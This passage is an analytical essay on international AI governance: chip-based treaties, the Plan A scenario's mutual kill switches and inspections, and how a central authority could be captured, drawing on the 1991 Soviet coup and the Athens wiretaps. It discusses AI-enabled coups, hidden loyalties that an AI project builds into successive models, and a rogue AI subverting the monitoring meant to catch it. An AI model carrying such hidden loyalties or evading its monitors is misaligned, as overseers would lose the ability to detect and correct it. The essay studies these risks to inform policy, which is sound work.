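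In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the focus on rogue AI is a mistake. He thinks the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it will confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Many people find a rogue ASI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. If Nielsen is right, even a perfectly obedient AI could give a Type-1 weapon to anyone who asked, and Bostrom's argument would apply unchanged.

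As a defense against a rogue AI, though, the Panopticon has a flaw that it doesn't have against human plotters. It depends on AI to interpret footage from billions of cameras, and the rogue AI might be the one interpreting it.

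## Proposals for a joint authority over AI alone

Under several proposals, a joint authority would monitor chips instead of people. It would control one industry and leave taxes, armies and ordinary law to existing states.

### Why compute might be enough

Advanced AI depends on chips that very few firms can make. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to a United Nations brief (2025). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity is owned by the United States, 15 per cent by China and 5 per cent by the European Union. If the American and Chinese governments supervised their own companies and let each other check, they would cover about 90 per cent of that capacity.

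The largest data centers are also hard to hide. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares them to small cities and notes that they use whole power plants' worth of electricity.

This advantage will not last if research into more efficient AI continues at its current pace. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a task that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 12 in four years. Anyone who wants to govern AI through its chips must therefore either stop that research, as Scher and colleagues propose, or achieve their goal before chips cease to matter, as the AI Futures Project would try to do in its Plan A.

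### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Their draft agreement has a close relative in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both texts measure training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs, and they share the same main limits:

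- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers must notify the authority in advance, and it can monitor the run or refuse it.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers need no permission.

Developers had already exceeded the upper limit in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. The annotated treaty adds a limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training of an existing model, which makes it harder to get around the ban by improving one.

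Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This threshold works well for the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach. But they would pass the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> in about two weeks, so the owner of a small, undeclared cluster could do so without inspectors noticing.

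Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to find the chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, measurements of power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, because tamper-resistant devices that could report how a chip is used still need development. The annotated treaty gives governments 120 days to gather their chips into declared facilities. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each one from an international airport within 12 hours, and it lets the authority demand that a country use fewer sites.

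Limits on hardware alone would gradually fail. If the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would achieve what 10<sup>24</sup> achieves now, and its developer would have almost no duty to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

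Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines the inspections. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to check on through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. They regret the need for this ban and want it to be narrow. Still, it is the part of the agreement closest to Bostrom's policing of people, because inspectors cannot monitor research by counting chips.

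### Who would decide, and for whom

The two texts differ most over who would be in charge. Scher and colleagues begin with a council of two, the United States and China, and argue that rules are quicker to change with fewer parties. The annotated treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency, whose 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

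If delay would create a security risk, the agency's Director-General can immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council confirms them. The council needs ten members for a quorum and a majority of those present and voting to confirm a change, so six countries could confirm new limits over the objections of both the United States and China. Someone trying to capture the agency could therefore control these rules for a month through one official, but would need six governments to control them for longer.

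Neither superpower seems likely to sign this. A council of just the two would protect each from being outvoted, but it could deadlock whenever they disagreed.

Most other countries would have little choice about taking part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They conclude that the halt has to cover everyone. Countries that joined would get security and access to permitted AI, while those that refused would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then economic sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate to other means of disrupting the work. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compare the danger of a single superintelligence built outside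 the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

An authority over AI alone would be much narrower than a world government, but it would claim a right to intervene in countries that had never granted it that right.

In response to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues argue that if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. Their proposed agreement would prevent this, and they think shared control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse of the agreement itself.

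The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Scher and colleagues also think developers are not on track to make superintelligence obedient. They consider extinction the most likely result of the race, and a dictatorship of ten people less likely. They may well be right that the agreement is better than the race, but their claim that it reduces the risk of tyranny, as opposed to extinction, depends on a scenario they consider improbable.

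They would keep the halt in place, potentially for decades, until researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems, though they acknowledge that the agreement might not last that long. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) They also chose to let existing chips stay in use, so a country that expelled its inspectors could quickly start a forbidden project. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

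### Plan A, step by step

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The scenario recommends the deal at its center and predicts what the deal would cause. It assumes that the American government makes wise choices. Other governments in the scenario act in their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

The United States and China sign the deal in 2029, after several alarming advances in AI. American officials want to slow down but fear that China would overtake them. China shares some of their worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Critics doubt that China would see a tie as an improvement, since it may expect to catch up without a deal. The team accepts that this expectation would weaken China's motive for signing, but points out that the prospect of China catching up would strengthen America's.

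The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. The few companies that design and make them are all in the United States, China or places where one of the two has great influence. The governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both sides watch the factories.

They then look for existing chips. Most are in enormous data centers, and sales records can help trace the rest. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that the search would find 98.5 per cent of them. The governments move these chips into licensed data centers, where each side can send auditors to check on the other. According to *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), monitoring would at first aim to show that the chips were only running models, and verified training would come later.

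Chip smuggling gives some reason to doubt the figure of 98.5 per cent, because smuggled chips lack accurate sales records. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A expects to miss.

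Doubling the stock would be enough to reduce these chips' share to 1.5 per cent, so the figure could be right by 2029 if smuggling did not also grow. But the percentage may be the wrong measure. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and 660,000 H100s is about what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025.

Once each government can see what the other is doing, the two let AI advance under a shared ceiling. Existing companies keep training and selling models, and the governments raise the ceiling together, by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems roughly match the most capable human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centers, where other AI systems and people watch them, and have them work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040, after governments have given AI systems they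 trust the final say over some dangerous powers.

AI research is public throughout this period so that many companies can reach the ceiling and no single company or country has the best AI to itself. The team forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Countries other than the two leaders can host data centers and receive a share of the wealth, but they have little say in the rules.

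Each of the two governments can also stop the other's AI. The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time, and the governments rely on cruder kill switches until that software is ready. The AI Futures Project calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. This arrangement differs from Barnett and Scher's proposed Off Switch because two rivals control it from the start.

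### Why Plan A has a deadline

A long halt would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but Plan A's team thinks the deal is unlikely to survive one. Astral Codex Ten points to the record of arms control. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for a few decades, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last of them expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

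Hidden chips are another reason for haste. The team calculates that if China concealed 1.5 per cent of its compute and used it to build the most dangerous military AI it could, that AI would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and methods would keep improving until a few scattered university-sized computers were enough to build a dangerous AI, and inspectors could no longer be confident of finding them. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

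The team considers the deal much more likely to collapse than to be cheated on successfully. It estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that a secret project would produce AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it, and a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal would dissolve or badly deteriorate by then. These estimates are judgments based on models of events that have never happened, but they explain why the team prefers controlled progress to a long halt. If the deal is as likely as not to fail by 2040, a plan that needs it to last until 2060 would probably fail.

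The opposite view is that progress under supervision is still too dangerous. The AI Futures Project has conceded that a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Some readers wanted Plan A to stop researchers from publishing better methods, since a method efficient enough to run on ordinary hardware would make the inspections useless. The team replied that Plan A is already designed to slow such discoveries by steering companies toward using more chips instead of better algorithms. It thinks restrictions on speech would leave the public less able to judge whether AI is safe.

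If only Washington and Beijing knew an extremely efficient method, either could use it to break the deal without the other finding out.

### How would two rivals settle a dispute?

Plan A explains in detail how each government could see and stop the other's AI, but it is vague about how they would agree on what to forbid. As Cotra (2026) points out in *Total research transparency would be nice*, the plan's main mechanism for making rules is to share all research. If one side dislikes what it sees, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

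In the Plan A scenario, the deal forbids a training method if most nations consider it unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. Critics call the deal incomplete because a country would have much the same influence under it as without it. States usually sign agreements to narrow what they have to bargain over. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, can take a complaint through an established procedure instead of relying on threats.

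The analogy with nuclear deterrence has a weakness too. Radar can show that a country has launched its missiles, but experts might disagree about whether an AI is dangerous, so if one government halted the chips, the other might not believe its reasons. A country that depended less on AI than its rival could even gain by provoking a halt on both sides.

The team debated how much structure to propose for the institution and decided to leave it loose. It says it would gladly adopt a better design, and that mutual transparency and the ability to halt would still be a significant improvement on today's race.

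This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a policy for the world, but it does not show that the two governments would sign. A president would have to give the country's main rival a switch that could cripple the national economy, in exchange for protection from a danger that many advisers would dispute. Critics also suspect that Plan A leaves out voting rules on purpose, because any rules that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable in Beijing. The 15-member council in the annotated treaty supports their suspicion, because its voting rules let other countries outvote both superpowers.

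### Is chip inspection a surveillance state?

Critics of Plan A also object to its monitoring equipment, which would give governments physical access to the information that passes through AI data centers. If businesses, politicians and private citizens all come to rely on AI, as the team expects, that information would include most of what they write and plan.

Plan A offers "zero data retention" for some consumer services, which means the provider keeps no record of a conversation. But critics note that the plan limits the fully private category to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion with no such protection. They also find nothing in the plan to make governments keep this promise, although it has an elaborate mechanism for keeping them in the deal.

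Alexander, who contributed some writing to Plan A, replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the proposed rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government, accept inspections and secure their stock. He admits that these controls heavily burden doctors and patients, who face extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but says that they leave most people unaffected. He guesses that chip making would go from about as regulated as the average American industry to more regulated than 95 per cent of industries.

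He also argues that ordinary computers would stay outside the system. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. Training a single frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of such devices roughly doubled, governments might have to cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or require chips that cannot train AI.

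Alexander adds that much of what critics fear has already happened. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules that require chip makers to check who their customers are, and he doesn't recall anyone warning of dystopia. OpenAI staff review some alarming conversations and debate whether to call the police.

The comparison with medicines works well for factories and sales records, but less well for activity inside a data center. A drug inspector learns how many pills a company has made, while an inspector with access to AI traffic could learn what people had asked and what they were planning. Governments can already demand records from AI companies, but they usually have to request them and give a reason, and direct access could remove that step.

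The team has since said that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of private use. It argues that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it.

Alexander concedes more on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. From 2030, Plan A would ban companies from training new ones. He calls this a real loss of freedom, though he suspects that companies may stop giving away such expensive products anyway. Plan A would make up for the ban by requiring companies to publish their research, so that others with enough chips could build comparable systems. But he worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

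Probably the most important objection to Plan A as a protection against capture is that the parts that concentrate power would work without the parts that spread it. Some critics think every plan of this kind has a similar version in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that those in charge would have good reason to choose that version. The team answers that concentration is a matter of degree, and that a consortium of several governments is much less bad than one dictator. It has also said that the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models. If that is right, the ban's drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits.

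### A world government that nobody planned

A central authority might also appear without any treaty. Forethought, the research organization that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the first project to build human-level AI could unintentionally become a world government. The project could use many copies of its AI to develop better AI. If progress then became fast enough, a lead of a few months could grow into economic and military superiority over every other country. Other states might remain formally independent, but they could no longer refuse the project's demands.

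The AI Futures Project similarly expects that if a company managed to align its AI, a tiny group of people would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of the group's options would amount to taking over the world.

This argument depends on AI progressing quickly. If progress stayed gradual and rivals remained close behind, nobody would gain enough of a lead to rule. But if the argument is even plausibly correct, deciding against a central authority would not guarantee that none emerges, because a race could produce one whose rules nobody outside a single company or government had discussed.

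Forethought therefore recommends taking the governance of any such project as seriously as a constitution. It prefers shared control by several countries to control by one, and wants new global arrangements to be explicitly temporary so that an early mistake does not become permanent. An expiry date helps only while the members can enforce it, and they may have no way to dissolve a project once it has the strongest AI in the world.

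### One shared laboratory

Some people who accept this argument would rather have the leading countries develop AI together in one international laboratory, where they would have no rival to beat and could be more careful. Existing proposals are often less ambitious. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that probably cannot individually compete with the United States and China. It argues that together they could produce frontier models and need to do so to protect their sovereignty, democratic values and security.

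A laboratory like this would spread power more widely, but it would not end the race and could easily add another competitor. A single laboratory for the whole world would remove the competitors, but it would also put the most capable AI in one place, where someone could seize it.

Scher and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align superintelligence. Cooperation removes the pressure to hurry, but it does not supply the missing knowledge. They do, however, list a cautious, globally monitored shared project among the conditions for eventually lifting their proposed ban.

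### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government has proposed anything close to these plans. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government has announced limits on training or inspections of the other's data centers.

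Other efforts are broader but less demanding. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The framework that the UN Secretary-General called for on 23 November is so far only a request to member states.

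American policy is the largest obstacle to a central authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Trump's tone has since softened, and in early November 2026 he said he did not mind guardrails. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

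People who want an agreement are therefore working on preparations that need less political will. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026), a co-author of Plan A, proposes that companies start by reporting how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. He argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips depends on this information, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

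The tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready for use either, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check for cheating. Better tools would let the data centers reopen.

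## How people could capture a central authority, and how often they have

A central AI authority would be run by people, and others would want to replace them. No world authority over AI exists yet, so the concern about capture rests partly on theory and partly on what has happened to smaller institutions with dangerous powers. Bostrom, the best-known advocate of taking the singleton seriously, also stated the main objection to it.

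### What a bad world order would lack

Bostrom observes in his 2005 note that single states can go bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". The existence of other states limits the damage a bad state does, and people living under a bad singleton would not have that protection. A state that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people leave, technology from elsewhere gradually gets in, and the example of a more successful society can inspire reform or revolution.

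East Germany is an example of these corrections. Its citizens could watch West German television, and tens of thousands of them left through neighbouring countries in 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell. One of the main arguments against world government from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, is that people harmed by such a government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by leaving.

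Bostrom's 2019 article adds a way this could happen without a tyrant. If a sufficiently harmful ideology or special interest group captured a world government, Bostrom writes, "it could be game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to govern. Even sincere and kind rulers could be wrong about something important that nobody was free to test. He also suspects that a world government would be more prone than national ones to drift from the public interest, because it would be further removed from the people it governed.

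An authority over AI alone would leave most of these corrections in place. People could still emigrate, and countries could still copy each other's schools and tax systems. The exception is AI policy. If the authority banned a line of research everywhere, no country could show that the research was safe, so a captor could keep the ban for selfish reasons without facing a counterexample.

### Caplan on how tyrannies end

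Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, asked whether a totalitarian regime could last if it ruled the whole world. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. In a 2005 Econlib preview of his essay, Caplan points out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" survived less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the rest of the world was lucky.

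Caplan's answer concerns succession, because a regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. A totalitarian state that shares the world with freer ones has to keep up with them, which exposes its future leaders to foreign ideas and prosperity, and some of them lose faith. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could shut those influences out. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem the main technological one.

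In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits the figure involves a lot of guesswork. He also describes a scenario in which "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government", and suggests that uniting against threats to humanity may be more dangerous than the threats.

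That comparison depends on the other dangers being "overblown". In the same post, Caplan says that nuclear war is the only danger that gives him pause in the volume containing his essay, which also covered AI. If AI is as dangerous as Barnett and Scher think, a 5 per cent risk over a thousand years might be worth accepting. His account of why tyrannies end doesn't depend on his view of AI, and I would expect it to hold even if that view is wrong.

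### Fear as the road to a world state

In an interview the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, argued that fear of catastrophe would bring about a world state. Two novels from the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, describe an Antichrist who takes over the world, but neither convincingly explains how. Thiel thinks the invention of nuclear weapons supplies an explanation, because a would-be world ruler could gain power "by talking about Armageddon all the time" and then offering peace and safety.

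Thiel's argument doesn't depend on theology. He uses "Antichrist" loosely, for a person, an ideology or a system that aims at world domination, and he cites Bostrom's article as a modern, secular case for the same world state. He expects that a government strong enough to stop dangerous AI would need to monitor "every keystroke everywhere". He accepts that the dangers are real and wants people to look for a path between catastrophe and tyranny, but he says they should worry far more about tyranny, because nobody else does.

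This last claim is wrong, since Bostrom and Caplan both published the worry years earlier. The claim about fear has more support. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks another catastrophe could speed up the creation of a singleton. However, neither body came close to ruling the world, and frightened governments seem much more willing to found institutions than to hand over their armies.

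Thiel and Sam Wolfe have since developed the argument in the religious journal *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises their latest essay, which portrays the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who uses the language of safety and global coordination, and AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky as unwittingly helping him. Lichtenberg objects that this figure closely resembles everyone who might regulate Thiel's own investments.

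Thiel's interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they do not refute it. Lichtenberg's other objection is better. If people who call for AI regulation are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is well designed. A warning about danger would count as evidence against whoever gave it, even if the danger were real.

### Why permanence matters

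A small chance of capture becomes a large one if it recurs every year and nobody can undo the result. Suppose that a central authority has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling permanently into the wrong hands. The chance that this happens at some point in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.39,

or about 39 per cent. The rate is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true one.

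This result depends mostly on the assumption that capture is permanent. If captures happened just as often but people took the authority back after ten years on average, the chance that a captor would control it at the end of the century would be only about 5 per cent. An authority that existed for only ten years would also have about a 5 per cent chance of permanent capture, which is one reason Forethought advises making new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

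The result is very sensitive to the rate. At 0.05 per cent a year, the risk over a century falls to about 5 per cent. Caplan's estimate is roughly 0.005 per cent a year if spread evenly over his thousand years, which is a hundredth of the rate in the illustration. But his figure also allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms, so the rate for an authority that already existed would be higher.

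Experience would be slow to show how likely capture is. Even if the true risk were 0.5 per cent a year, an authority would have a 78 per cent chance of getting through its first fifty years without being captured. Its supporters could easily mistake such a record for proof that it was safe.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. A young institution might become more secure as its rules and habits settled. If the rate halved after every decade, the total for the century would be a little under 10 per cent. The rate could also rise if the tools for seizing power improved faster than the means of preventing it.

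Supporters of a central authority can use the same arithmetic. A 0.5 per cent yearly chance that a rogue AI causes human extinction also comes to 39 per cent over a century, and extinction is certainly permanent. The arithmetic therefore doesn't favour either having an authority or not having one, but it does mean that a comparison of the two has to include how long each risk would last, as well as how large it is this year.

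### Brittle institutions

Caplan and Thiel worry mainly about tyranny, while Cihon, Maas and Kemp focus on the more ordinary ways international bodies go wrong. Cihon and colleagues call central institutions "brittle", meaning vulnerable to regulatory capture or to changes they were not designed to handle. The stability that protects such an institution from passing political moods also makes it hard to reform, so the regime, they write, "might break before it bends". Its power also increases the harm it can do if captured.

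They also argue that failure would do more damage because one institution would handle so many issues. A very public failure of the main AI institution could discredit later and better proposals. Replacing it would also take time. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If governments had to replace a captured AI authority in the same way, whoever had captured it would have at least that long to entrench themselves.

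Separate institutions would fail as completely as a captured central authority only if all of them were captured at once. This is reassuring only if their failures are independent. If ten bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of being captured by a different lobby, the chance of all ten being captured would be one in ten billion. If a single government or company could influence all ten, the chance might be close to 10 per cent.

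Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that only powerful actors have the resources to attend every meeting. A large technology company might therefore find ten obscure committees easier to win over than one prominent agency that journalists watch closely. They conclude that brittleness depends much more on an institution's design than on centralisation. That seems right for lobbying, which most of their evidence concerns, but not for an armed takeover, because the people attempting it do not intend to follow the institution's rules.

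### Coups that need fewer people

Taking over a government has always required many helpers. A dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit, because a leader could replace them with AI systems that would not refuse.

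Forethought thinks this could begin innocently. During an international crisis, an army might rush to buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state could later give an illegal order, and some of the robots would obey it. They would not need to make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units stayed out.

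The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI project might tell the project's AI systems to build it into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. Eventually a government might use these models to design or operate its weapons. Inspectors would test the weapons first, but perhaps only the project's own AI would be good enough to find the loyalty.

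In a third route, a few people with sole access to the best AI for hacking, planning and persuasion could use it to break into military systems or outmanoeuvre their opponents, even if the army used no AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or billions of copies of an AI as capable as a human expert.

A single central project would make most of this easier. Several projects that are about equally advanced can check each other's systems for hidden loyalties, and their AI systems can monitor one another. A lone project with a large lead would know more about hiding a loyalty than any outsider knew about finding one. With no competitors, it would also have less reason to share its best models. If every ministry and military unit depended on its AI, one hidden flaw would be present in all of them.

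Forethought also sees advantages in centralisation, which could reduce the pressure to race, leave more money for safety and make it harder for foreign spies to steal the models. It therefore recommends avoiding a central project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks, and protecting any such project against coups from the start.

This argument applies much more to some central authorities than to others. A shared laboratory that built the world's most capable AI would pose the danger Forethought describes. An agency of inspectors with no advanced AI of its own would not, and the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could reduce the risk of this kind of coup by preventing anyone from building the AI that the coup would require. The agency would come closer to posing the same danger if its inspectors came to rely on AI auditors, or if it acquired automated weapons to enforce its orders.

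AI could also remove the weakness that Caplan thought would bring most tyrannies down. Forethought points out that the leaders of a coup could use AI to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. An AI does not grow old, and it need not be curious about how people live abroad. (It might also have goals of its own, which would be a different kind of capture.)

### How often does it happen?

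The best figures are for national governments. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. If there were about 140 independent countries on average over that period, the rate was a little over 2 per cent per country per year, more than four times the rate in the illustration above. However, most of these coups were reversible, and coups have become less common in recent decades and are rare in established democracies. An authority run jointly by rival governments might be harder to seize than a single government, or easier, because no one government would feel responsible for guarding it.

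No similar count exists for global bodies or for surveillance and command systems. The well-documented cases are a biased sample, because a capture becomes known only if the captor fails or somebody notices. A fully successful capture might look like an institution doing its job. Researchers therefore cannot use individual cases to estimate how likely capture is, but they can use them to learn how it works and what ends it.

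### The Soviet nuclear briefcases

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest at his holiday residence in Foros, Crimea. He had with him the "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal that let him authorise the use of nuclear weapons. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates evidence that Russian prosecutors later gathered about what happened to the briefcase.

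At 4:32 p.m. the officers guarding the briefcase lost contact with Moscow. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the president's communications and had cut them off. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer on duty that the lines were supposed to be down and would stay down for 24 hours. In Moscow, the colonel responsible for the system heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The next day the General Staff, the military high command, ordered the officers back to Moscow, where they handed over the terminal with its memory erased.

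Gorbachev got his connection back only after he returned to Moscow early on 22 August, according to The Moscow Times, so he was without it for a little over three days. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?*, written just after the coup, reported that the plotters had held the nuclear codes for 76 hours. Bostrom mentions in a note that coup leaders at one point held all three Soviet briefcases.

People who held the briefcases could not necessarily use them. The two briefcases besides the president's belonged to the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev. Tsypkin describes both men as supporters of the coup, although the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction saying that nobody had established this about Moiseev. Once the president's briefcase disappeared, operators in Moscow deactivated the other two. The plotters' figurehead, Vice-President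 Gennady Yanaev, could not access the command network. The heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force were sceptical about the coup, and Tsypkin's sources suggest that they agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces.

Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to take control of the weapons, and that the weakness was political. Officers who were supposed to answer only to the president let the KGB cut him off because they were used to fearing it. The General Staff could still launch a retaliatory strike without him, and for three days the only people who could have used the arsenal were generals with no legitimate civilian leader above them. US Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about this in Moscow on 2 September and "was not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021), which published a record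 of the conversation.

The plotters found it much easier to take the system away from its rightful owner than to use it themselves. With nuclear weapons, that is safer than the reverse, but it would be less reassuring with an AI Off Switch. If a rogue AI were spreading, three days without anyone able to give the order could be enough to lose control of it. The outcome in 1991 also depended on commanders who saw that the coup was going badly and decided not to help, and in Forethought's scenarios AI would replace people like them.

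### Wiretaps in Athens and the United States

In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders installed software in the network of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, explains that the company's switches, the computers that connect calls, contained a function for lawful wiretaps. The intruders turned it on for about 100 phones and sent a copy of each conversation to 14 phones of their own. Their targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy.

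Vodafone had not been using the wiretap function, which came with a routine software upgrade in 2003. The company had not bought the separate program that normally handles police requests and keeps a list of authorised wiretaps, which auditors can compare with those actually running. Without that program, Vodafone had no good way to notice that somebody was tapping phones. The intruders also altered the commands technicians would have used to list active software, so that their own software did not appear.

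The tapping lasted about seven months and was discovered by accident. In January 2005 some text messages from another phone company failed to arrive, and Vodafone asked Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer of the switches, to find out why. Ericsson reported the rogue software on 4 March. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed four days later, which probably warned the culprits and made them harder to trace. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who they were. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million.

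This case is a serious problem for Bostrom's suggestion that governments could build a powerful surveillance system and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that police may activate only with a warrant. Sanchez argues that even if officials followed the rules for years, the system would be hard to dismantle and too useful to anyone who later wanted to abuse it. In Athens, intruders turned on a wiretapping system that its owner had never used, and they did not have to wait for a bad government to do so.

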